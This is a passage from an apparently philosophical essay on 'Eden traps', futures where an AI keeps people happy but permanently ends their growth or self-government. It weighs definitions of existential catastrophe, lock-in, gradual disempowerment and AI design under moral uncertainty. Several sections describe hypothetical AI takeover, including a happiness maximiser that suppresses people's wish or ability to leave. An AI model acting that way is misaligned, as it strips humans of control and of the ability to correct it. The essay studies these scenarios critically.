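- Crunch: human life continues, but humans can never develop into posthumans.
- Shriek: some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimper: a posthuman civilisation arises, then changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

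He lists *Brave New World* as a crunch, because its world government stops technological progress. He classes a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang if it kills everyone, for instance by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. Most Eden traps would be shrieks on this scheme, since a superintelligence would be using its power to produce only one of the many things worth having.

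The cellist's world, where an AI keeps people happy and accomplished but stops all new discoveries, looks more like a crunch. Bostrom considers nearly the same case in a note about a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this could be a "whimper", because it would be a shriek unless the AI were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. He probably meant "crunch", since the note is in his section on crunches and its reasoning fits them much better. If so, the cellist's world is a shriek, although only the AI in it is posthuman. This fits poorly with his description of posthumans as enhanced beings that we might one day become, since no human became the AI.

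Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek, because almost all of them would be dead. By that standard, an Eden trap that cured ageing tomorrow could be better than a free civilisation that took a century to do it.

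He similarly allows that humanity's decision to die out would not be a disaster if it really were better not to exist, as Silenus tells King Midas in the Greek myth. A hedonist can likewise argue that a universe full of happiness is not a shriek, because if happiness is all that is desirable, such a universe is not a narrow band of what is desirable.

### Why an Eden trap is not usually a whimper

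Bostrom took his terms partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". His whimper comes after posthumanity and is caused mainly by competition, so it differs from a comfortable world with nothing left to strive for, although such a world sounds like a whimper in the ordinary sense.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen, both beginning with uploaded minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. In the first, these minds save money by buying in arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialised modules. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. In the end, there may be no conscious minds left, only a rich and intricate society that is "uninhabited" because nobody benefits from it. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive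 drudgery, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games and dancing disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Small differences in efficiency can grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. The first group's wealth grows by 10% a year. The second group spends some of its time dancing and talking, and its wealth grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first group is about 96 times as rich as the second. The dancers are still far richer than they were, and if their property is secure, only their share of the total has shrunk. Bostrom says this may or may not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost. If their property is not secure, the first group can take it, and the dancers may die out.

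In one kind of whimper, nobody is in control and enjoyment disappears, though intelligence and technology may flourish. An Eden trap is nearly the reverse, since an AI is in control and enjoyment flourishes at the expense of everything else.

The remedy for a whimper could make an Eden trap more likely. Bostrom argues that the only way to prevent harmful competition may be to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax the most ruthless competitors to protect the dancers. A singleton might be a democratic world government that contains many different ways of life, or it might be a superintelligence. If that superintelligence cared only about happiness, it would have the power to create an Eden trap.

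An Eden trap could still be a whimper if, for example, a posthuman civilisation flourished for a million years, then slowly handed its affairs to an AI that made everyone content and let everything else lapse. None of the worlds in the earlier sections developed this way.

### Lost potential and lost expected value

In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom reorganised his categories around technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Besides extinction, the categories are permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed; and cases in which it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

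With these categories, we don't have to decide whether an AI counts as posthuman. The society in *Brave New World* is a case of permanent stagnation. The cellist's world is probably a flawed realisation, because the AI may have all the technology there is, even though it lets no one study it. But "dismally" flawed is a strong description of a world where people love each other and play Bach superbly.

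In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could be futures without humans, futures without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. According to *Dystopia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he divides these dystopias into undesired ones, which none of their inhabitants want, enforced ones, which some want, and desired ones, which most want. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is an enforced dystopia.

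An Eden trap could only be a desired dystopia. This category matters because it recognises that most people in a world may want it as it is and be wrong about its value. Bostrom is less clear about this. In 2002 he described a terminal outcome as one that kills people or radically reduces their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Mond's citizens aspire to the lives they have, so judged by their own aspirations, nothing terminal has happened to them. To count their world as a crunch, we have to judge it by what people would have wanted without the conditioning, or by a standard that does not depend on what anyone wants.

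Bostrom and Ord both refer to potential, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) point out a problem with this in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. If a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping, it seems wrong to say that no existential catastrophe has happened. But if people do escape, their potential was never permanently lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, the regime causes a second catastrophe if it later removes the last hope of escape.

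Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines this definition by measuring the loss against the expected value of humanity's future, which is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A catastrophe is existential if it destroys a large fraction of that amount. She suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

She also concludes that the most useful meaning of "potential" is expected value, and rejects two alternatives. If it meant the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing could destroy it, because even a 1% chance of overthrowing a dictatorship would keep that future possible. If it meant how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, it would leave out many of the disasters people worry about, which are disasters because humanity would not act well.

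This change can affect whether an Eden trap counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, and that humanity has a 40% chance of flourishing and a 60% chance of extinction. The expected value is 40. An AI then takes over and permanently establishes a happy world worth 50. Humanity has lost the chance of a future worth twice as much, but the expected value has risen from 40 to 50, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. If the happy world is worth only 10, the expected value falls by 75%, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss but not if it is a 90% loss.

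The same Eden trap could therefore be a catastrophe for a civilisation with excellent prospects but better than the likely alternative for one on the brink of nuclear war.

### Verdicts on the imagined worlds

The table applies these definitions to eight worlds from the earlier sections. It assumes that happiness is only a modest part of what a future could be worth, and that people had a good chance of a free future before the AI or government took over.

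| World | Categories of 2002 and 2013 | Unrecoverable dystopia? | Large loss of expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Perhaps a shriek and a flawed realisation, because the AI's rule is permanent, though it allows many kinds of life | Probably not, because most people lead rich lives | Only if shared self-government is worth a great deal |
| "Failed Utopia #4-2" | None, because the AI is dead and people can rebuild | No, because people can still change their world | Probably not, because growth and self-government can continue |
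| "Friendship Is Optimal" | Shriek and flawed realisation, because uploaded people can live only as ponies | Desired, if life as a pony lacks most of what matters | Yes, because one way of life replaces all the others |
| *Brave New World* | Crunch and permanent stagnation, because the state stops science | Desired, because most citizens like a life without love, art or knowledge | Yes, if the Controllers can stay in power |
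| The cellist's world | Shriek and flawed realisation, because an advanced AI holds people back | Doubtful, because love and great art survive | Yes, if most of the future's value lay in growth beyond human limits |
| Bostrom's solved world | None, because people can go on growing | No, because people are free to change it | No, and it may be a large gain |
| Experience machines for everyone | Shriek and flawed realisation, because people only seem to achieve things | Desired, in that people like the lives they think they lead | Yes, if contact with reality matters a great deal |
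| Hedonium | Shriek and flawed realisation if the AI counts as intelligent life from Earth, and otherwise extinction | No, because no civilisation is left | Yes, because pleasure is all that remains |

The verdicts depend on what has value, how much of it is lost, and whether people can leave the state they are in. A different answer to any of these questions can change a whole row. For example, someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves, and that nothing else is worth much without it, will move Tegmark's planet from "perhaps" to "yes". Someone who thinks Tegmark's AI might one day step down will move it toward "no".

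Hedonists who want as much happiness as possible would change the table most. They would call hedonium the best outcome. Greaves accepts something close to this, writing that a takeover by an AI that felt nothing, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. But the same hedonists could call *Brave New World* a catastrophe, because it leaves the rest of the universe empty when it could be full of happy minds. The cellist's world would be a catastrophe for the same reason if her AI never looked beyond the Earth. A true maximiser of total happiness would look further, so these hedonists have more to fear from a lazy or cautious AI than from the maximiser that worries other people.

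The meaning of "humanity" also affects the last row. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Ord's definition covers the potential of humanity's descendants as well as that of *Homo sapiens*. If the tiny blissful minds are our descendants, humanity has survived as something very simple. If they are only products of the AI, like its computers, humanity has ended. Nothing about the minds themselves settles which description is right, so it is probably more useful to ask how much their existence is worth.

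### Lock-in and the right of exit

Anyone who calls a world an Eden trap is predicting how hard it would be to leave. Nobody can observe that a state is permanent, since even a regime that has lasted a thousand years might soon fall.

In one of Greaves's examples, a totalitarian dictatorship will probably last until humans go extinct, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. She thinks this is still an existential catastrophe. But it matters a great deal whether the 1% is the total chance of escape or the chance in each century. A 1% chance in each century, independent of what happened before, gives people a 63% chance of escaping within 10,000 years and a 99% chance within 50,000. That is a short time in the life of a galaxy, so most of the future could still go well. But a happiness maximiser would treat the chance of escape as a threat to future happiness and try to reduce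 it. If it halved the chance every century, people's chance of ever escaping would be less than 2%.

People might also be wrong about whether they can leave. Greaves imagines another dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else remains hopeful and organises a resistance. Learning the truth later would be terrible news for them, but Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over. People in an Eden trap might never learn that they are trapped, because they would be content and have little reason to test whether they could change things.

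An AI's builders could try to prevent lock-in by giving everyone a right of exit, but a right to leave one's own situation is much weaker than a right to change the system. On Tegmark's planet, a woman can move from the religious sector to the knowledge sector whenever she likes, but the AI rules every sector. To escape it, she would need somewhere else to go, enough resources to live there, and a guarantee that the AI would not follow her. She would also need to know where she was, and people in experience machines do not know that.

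Suppose people could leave and build something better, but nobody does. Humanity has lost none of its potential if that means the best it could achieve, but nearly all of it if that means expected value, because people almost certainly won't leave. The second answer seems harsh if people have looked at the alternatives and prefer what they have, but it seems right if the AI has removed their capacity for boredom or raised them never to wonder what lies outside.

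The difference is whether people would leave if they came to want something else. An exit can protect a great deal even if few people use it. In a world of ten billion people, if one in a million left each generation, that would be 10,000 people, enough to start a small town. If they could take resources with them and grow, their descendants might eventually create most of what an Eden trap would have prevented. But they would need to be allowed to settle other star systems, not just a reservation like the one in New Mexico where John grew up.

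A happiness maximiser would not offer such an exit unless required to, since leaving would probably make people less happy. It would also have reason to stop people from wanting to leave. The builders would therefore have to protect people's wish to leave as well as the exit, and the wish is much harder to protect with a rule.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

In most of the imagined worlds, an AI takes over quickly, and it is easy to say when the catastrophe happened. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. As AI systems take over these tasks, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. The changes reinforce each other. For example,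 a state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and can then more easily pass laws that favour those companies. People could permanently lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power, and Kulveit and colleagues regard that loss as an existential catastrophe.

The process they describe would not normally lead to an Eden trap, because nothing in it aims at happiness. People who have lost their influence might be neglected or miserable. But the process could lead to an Eden trap if people gave up control in return for happiness, perhaps by first letting AI systems settle their family quarrels, then choose their careers, and finally make their laws. Each decision might turn out better than when people made it themselves. By the time anyone wanted to take back control, there might be no judges, officials or engineers left who knew how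 to work without the AI.

Gradual loss is a problem for any definition that requires a single disastrous event. Suppose a society takes twenty steps, each of which removes 10% of the future's remaining expected value. No single step destroys a large fraction of it, but only 12% is left after the twentieth. One of Greaves's definitions deals with this by comparing the expected value at two times and counting a large enough loss as a catastrophe that occurred somewhere between them. In this example, the loss from before the first step to after the last is 88%.

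A slow route gives people more chances to notice what is happening and stop it, while a sudden takeover might give them none. But people are also more likely to resist a sudden takeover if they can. Each small step on a slow route may be popular, and it is hard to campaign against a system that has just helped people, for example by saving their marriages.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that humanity may well survive the arrival of superintelligent AI and live very comfortably, despite losing control for good. The AIs would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. If the AIs cared about people even slightly, they could give them excellent lives using a tiny share of the available resources. Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and expects the AIs to keep nearly all of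 them.

Nesov thinks this would still be a grave loss. A mind needs matter to run on, so people with a tiny share of the universe could never grow to the level of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs short, their civilisation would have to shrink or end much earlier than it otherwise would. He writes that people's potential would be "cut short". He does not use the term "existential catastrophe" in the post, but Bostrom and Ord use it to mean a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

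Readers of the post doubted that the AIs would be so generous. One repeated Yudkowsky's analogy: leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might be no greater a sacrifice for an AI enclosing the Sun than giving away a couple of dollars would be for a billionaire, but billionaires do not hand everyone a couple of dollars. The readers' doubt is a reason to fear extinction instead, and it does not show that comfortable disempowerment would be acceptable.

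Nesov's argument needs some adjustment for Eden traps. The AIs he describes leave people with too little because they want the rest for themselves, whereas a happiness maximiser might use every galaxy for people's benefit and still not let them grow. In both cases, though, people live well but can never become anything more.

The argument is weaker if nobody wants to become more than human. Someone who agrees with Agar that posthuman lives would be of little value to humans could accept humanity having only one galaxy, or even one planet, without much regret. She might still object that her descendants would have no say. If the AIs have lives worth living, some of the value that people lost may have gone to them. But Nesov does not count AIs as part of humanity's future unless people would endorse them after understanding them properly.

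### Whether the label blurs different disasters

Many people will think it perverse to put a planet of healthy, happy people in the same category as one where everyone is dead. They may also worry that the word "catastrophe" will lose its force if people use it for worlds that others would love to live in.

The usual reply is that existential catastrophes are grouped by the potential they destroy, and need not be equally bad. A promising violinist who loses a hand and one who dies both lose the career they might have had, but dying is worse. Existential catastrophes can differ in severity even more. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that some fates are worse than extinction for a civilisation, just as some are worse than death for a person. They add a "hellish" level of severity above the terminal one. In their simple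 scoring system, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a life that never exists as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. With ten billion people, an Eden trap would score +10 billion, extinction 0 and a world of general misery −10 billion.

Suffering on this scale can also occur without an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which the world returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, but humanity's later prospects would be intact. The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats the three kinds of catastrophe as overlapping categories. An Eden trap is an existential catastrophe with little or no suffering.

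The reply works well for Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, though Ord's "little or no value" already excludes many happy worlds from counting as existential catastrophes. It works less well for Greaves's definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe only if it is at least nearly as bad as human extinction. Anyone who calls an Eden trap an existential catastrophe in her sense really is saying that it is at least nearly that bad. A pluralist who thinks happiness is worth a good deal should then not use the label, however much she regrets what people have lost.

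Even on the definitions based on potential, calling an Eden trap an existential catastrophe can lead to bad decisions. Under Maxipok, which Bostrom proposed only as a rule of thumb, one maximises the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose that one plan has a 10% chance of a free future and a 90% chance of an Eden trap, while another has a 15% chance of a free future and an 85% chance of extinction. If the Eden trap is an existential catastrophe, Maxipok favours the second plan. But if a free future is worth 100, the Eden trap 20 and extinction 0, the first plan has an expected value of 28 and the second only 15. Maxipok goes wrong here because it treats all existential catastrophes alike, so it works best when they are about equally bad.

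Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever one means extinction, because everybody understands it. Similarly, someone worried about Eden traps could say "permanent loss of self-government" or "a permanent end to growth". With these phrases, people can understand what they would lose, and a hedonist can agree that the loss has occurred while denying that it matters.

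## How much value is lost, and how to choose when theories disagree

How bad an Eden trap would be depends on how good the future could otherwise have been. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity survives this century from the value of the future if it does. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10% as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives would add 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much.

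MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. He defines survival as avoiding a future worth almost nothing. An Eden trap could therefore count as a disappointing survival or as a failure to survive, depending on how much its happiness is worth.

### The common-sense utopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" that most people would be delighted with. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Science keeps advancing, war has ended, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close this comes to the best feasible future.

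MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value with gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the best future and extinction. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their forum summary of the essay (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username), offers a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they think this intuition is mistaken.

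One of their reasons is that the value of the future may depend on factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity multiplied together. In their simplest model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48.

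The value of the cellist's world depends heavily on whether we multiply its scores or average them. People there love each other and play superbly, but nobody can discover anything new. Suppose the world scores a perfect 1 on four factors and 0.05 on growth. Multiplying the five scores gives 0.05, while averaging them gives 0.81.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model by comparing it to a person's life. Someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to excellent. The comparison works because depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else. It is less clear that an end to discovery would spoil the cellist's friendships or her music. If it wouldn't, growth adds to the value of the other goods rather than multiplying it, and her world has lost much less.

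### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

On many views, two galaxies of good lives are twice as good as one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one twenty-billionth of the best feasible value. How the galaxies are used also matters. If the best use of resources produces far more value than almost any other, putting every galaxy to a pleasant but second-rate use would still lose nearly all of the feasible value.

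Hedonists who want as much happiness as possible are as fussy as anyone about what the future should contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if only experience matters, a future of friendship, striving and understanding might be a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth.

An easygoing view needs an upper limit on value that is low enough for an ordinary good civilisation to approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several versions. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, everything humanity does covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve. That stretch is almost straight, so in practice each extra galaxy again adds about as much value as the last.

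The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. It then matters how the view combines good and bad things. If it counts them separately, even a tiny proportion of suffering could cancel much of the good. Suppose the limit is the same size for each, and one star system of either gets halfway to its limit. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If people settled all of them and used one part in 10²² for something terrible, the bad things would add up to a whole star system and cancel half of the best possible value.

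If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it is easygoing. But then a future containing a million galaxies of good, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad and a single common-sense utopia would count as mostly great, because the good and bad galaxies cancel out. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

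This argument by elimination rejects each easygoing view because it has a counterintuitive result, but fussy views have such results too. On a view that counts every galaxy equally, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Readers who find that at least as hard to believe as the result about cancelling galaxies have little reason to give up the easygoing view.

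Anyone judging an Eden trap also has to distinguish fussiness about how big the future is from fussiness about which goods it contains. A hedonist who counts every galaxy may object to the size of the cellist's world, but not to the missing discoveries. A perfectionist might be content with one planet but consider a world without growth a failure at any size. Someone who puts a low upper limit on value and adds goods together may think the cellist has most of what matters.

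Even on the fussiest view, life in a low-scoring world need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be vastly better than the world today, and that its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

### Objections to the argument

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, objected in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary that if value is a product of very many factors, people who fix one will still have most of the others wrong. They might raise the future from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth, but they would do far more good by protecting a world that would otherwise get everything right. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that people could also act in worlds where society has already got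 all but one of them right.

If growth is the only flaw in the cellist's world, restoring it raises the world's value from 0.05 to 1. If the other four factors are each at 0.1, restoring growth raises the value only from 0.000005 to 0.0001. On the product model, preventing an Eden trap is therefore most valuable when the future would otherwise be excellent.

Another critic, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, points out that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result, so the product can't represent futures that could be worse than extinction. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat vast numbers of digital beings. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep their argument focused, but don't think they are very unlikely.

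This omission makes Eden traps look worse by comparison than they should, because a happiness maximiser would have strong reason to prevent suffering. If a free future has a 70% chance of being worth 0.3 and a 30% chance of being worth −0.6, its expected value is 0.03, which is less than the cellist's 0.05.

In the discussion thread, the philosopher Rafael questioned whether people should aim at the best future at all, since they will probably miss it. He compared society to a ship that should keep moving towards better regions of the sea rather than search for one small island. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would recommend much the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. Rafael then raised a problem described by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, which is that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.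 An Eden trap could be such an improvement, because it might make life much better for nearly everyone alive but prevent anyone from ever leaving for somewhere better.

### Whether futures are either near-best or near-worthless

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects Dichotomy, the idea that all futures are either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. If Dichotomy were true, it would be easy to say how much value is lost in an Eden trap. The paper considers three arguments for Dichotomy, including that value has a low upper limit.

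Another argument is that any good enough society will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who rules the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Likewise, a happiness maximiser need not act on what it learns.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If hedonism is true, valorium is hedonium. If this argument is right, any future without valorium would be nearly worthless by comparison.

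The evidence for such extreme differences is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. But people's sense of brightness or loudness rises much more slowly than the light or sound itself, and pleasure may work similarly.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare ten years of experiences as good as their best so far with three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. Most readers will probably prefer the ten good years, or at least be unsure, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But engineered minds might feel far better than anyone can now imagine.

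MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others. This is more cautious than the 2025 essay, which argued that they probably are.

They give two further reasons to reject Dichotomy. First, different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of the galaxies went to people who used them in the best way, the future could have about a third of the best possible value. Second, nobody knows which of these theories is right, and averaging over several theories usually gives a spread of values rather than two extremes.

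A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggested that most lasting arrangements that move us away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. This form is more relevant to Eden traps than the strong one, because every Eden trap is such an arrangement. But he offered it as an intuition, and an Eden trap would be an exception for someone who thinks that goods add up.

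### Choosing between hedonism and pluralism

The designers of a powerful AI might have to choose its goals without knowing which theory of value is true. Suppose their credence (degree of belief) is 60% in hedonism and 40% in pluralism. For each world, they multiply its hedonist score by 0.6 and its pluralist score by 0.4, then add the results. The numbers are invented, and the best possible score on each theory is 1.

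| World | Hedonist's score | Pluralist's score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happiness | 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Mixed, if ordinary lives are very inefficient | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 99% of resources for happiness, 1% for plural goods | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

The designers think hedonism is more likely to be true, but they should still choose the mixed world because its expected value is 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the all-happiness world. The all-happiness world loses nearly all value if pluralism is true, whereas the mixed world keeps 60% of the value if hedonism is true. The two worlds would have equal expected value if the designers' credence in hedonism were 68%.

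The third row changes one assumption. The hedonist's 0.6 is plausible if both worlds contain ordinary people, but hedonium might produce a thousand times as much happiness from the same resources. (Shulman and Bostrom's figures for digital minds gave a factor of 1,200.) The hedonist would then value the mixed world at only 0.001, and its expected value would be 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the other world. The designers should choose the mixed world only if their credence in hedonism is below about 46%. Which world is better can therefore depend on how much more happiness hedonium would produce, a question on which MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic.

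The split in the last row avoids most of the conflict. The hedonist gives up only 1% of the resources, and the pluralist gets most of what she wants, because 1% of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million galaxies. This split is better than the all-happiness world unless the designers are more than 98.7% confident in hedonism.

The pluralist's score of 0.8 depends on plural goods having steeply diminishing returns, so that the first 1% of resources does most of the good. If her score instead rose in a straight line, from 0.05 with no resources to 0.9 with all of them, it would be only 0.0585 with 1%. The split would then score 0.617, slightly less than the all-happiness world. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on most plausible views, value rises in close to a straight line at this scale. If they are right about pluralism too, dividing the resources is a much worse option than it looks in the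 table. The pluralist's score also depends on her not minding what happens in the other 99% of the universe.

All the expected scores depend on the assumption that one point for the hedonist is worth as much as one point for the pluralist. This is hard to justify, since the two theories have no common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill criticise the method of giving every theory's best future the same score. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to give less than a billionth as much weight as before to views on which every galaxy matters, which seems absurd.

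The ranking in the example depends on this choice. If hedonism's points are worth more than about 1.4 times as much as pluralism's, the all-happiness world beats the ordinary mixed world. The 99-to-1 split loses to the all-happiness world only if hedonism's points are worth more than 50 times as much. Even then, the designers could set aside less. If hedonism's points were worth a thousand times as much, reserving 0.01% of resources (two million galaxies) for other goods would still be worthwhile, provided this raised pluralism's score from 0.05 to more than 0.2.

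Moorhouse and MacAskill found a similar sensitivity when they compared two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They gave equal credence to three kinds of utilitarianism. The cautious plan wins easily if the gap between extinction and the best future is set to the same size for every view. The plans come out nearly level if each view's scores are scaled to have the same spread. The ambitious plan wins if the scales are set by comparing views in pairs and matching gains or losses that both seem to value equally. So designers who calculate expected scores still have to make a moral judgement when they choose the scale.

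### What designers could do

Designers could respond to this uncertainty by **listing several goods in the objective**. If they list growth and the AI understands it correctly, the AI has a reason to let the cellist's great-granddaughter discover something new. A list can prevent any Eden trap that would come from leaving out a good, provided the designers thought of that good. As in the example of dividing 100 units, the objective should also multiply the goods or give each one diminishing returns.

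The list will probably be incomplete. Besides well-being, Moorhouse and MacAskill name about a dozen issues on which a future society could make a disastrous mistake, including the rights of digital beings, the value of diversity and the balance between happiness and suffering. They expect to have missed many more. The man in "Failed Utopia #4-2" had 107 precautions, but they didn't protect his world's families. Some goods, such as self-government, are also hard for an AI to supply, because people aren't governing themselves if an AI runs everything for them, however well it does so.

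Another response is to make the AI **stop at "enough"**. The designers could ask it to make everyone who wants to be happy reasonably happy, with high probability, and to leave all remaining resources alone. An AI that obeyed would have no reason to turn galaxies into hedonium, or to abolish algebra for one last gain in happiness. This blocks the Eden traps that result from pushing happiness to its limit.

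But an AI that aims only for enough happiness has no reason to protect anything else. If banning science is one of several easy ways to reach its target, it may ban science. It might also build a maximiser, since that would reliably meet the target. The designers also have to decide how much happiness is enough. A hedonist who counts the happiness possible in every galaxy would say that stopping at one happy planet loses almost all the possible value.

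The designers could avoid choosing the goods themselves by having the AI defer to idealised human wishes. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. This would block an Eden trap that people would reject if they understood it. Stephen Grass would not have woken up on Mars, and the AI would not put people in experience machines if their better-informed selves would refuse.

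Following people's idealised wishes gives no protection if those wishes favour an Eden trap. Perhaps people who understood everything would become hedonists and ask for hedonium. Hedonists would say that this was the right answer, while others would suspect that the idealising had gone wrong. People's idealised wishes may also differ. In a later essay, which MacAskill quotes in his reply to Shulman, he and Moorhouse argue that if the best futures are a very narrow target, the preferences humans share are not enough to make those wishes converge. Something else, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, would have to bring about agreement. Whoever designs the procedure must also decide which people to include and how far to change them. Even if the AI got every answer right, it would be acting on a prediction of what people would decide, so they might still lose their shared self-government.

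Designers who doubt that people will ever agree could **share resources among theories**, as in the 99-to-1 split or Bostrom's proposal to leave humans one galaxy. This would prevent hedonium from covering the whole universe and an Eden trap from including everyone, but it wouldn't prevent smaller Eden traps. The hedonists' share might consist entirely of them, and people born there would need a way to leave.

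Sharing requires diminishing returns, and it also works badly for goods that cannot be divided. Someone who wants humanity to govern itself as a whole does not get 1% of that by receiving 1% of the galaxies. A theory that nobody has thought of yet would get no share. To win a larger share, groups might also threaten to create things that others hate, and one of the *Better Futures* essays treats such threats as a serious obstacle to compromise. Finally, the division has to last. A happiness maximiser in charge of 99% of the resources would want the rest, so someone would have to bind it with prohibitions it could not get around.

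The designers could also put off the decision and **keep the future open during a "long reflection"**, Ord and MacAskill's term for a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and people debate what the best society would be. MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many flourishing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. Forethought, the research organisation that published his essays, compares aiming for viatopia to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

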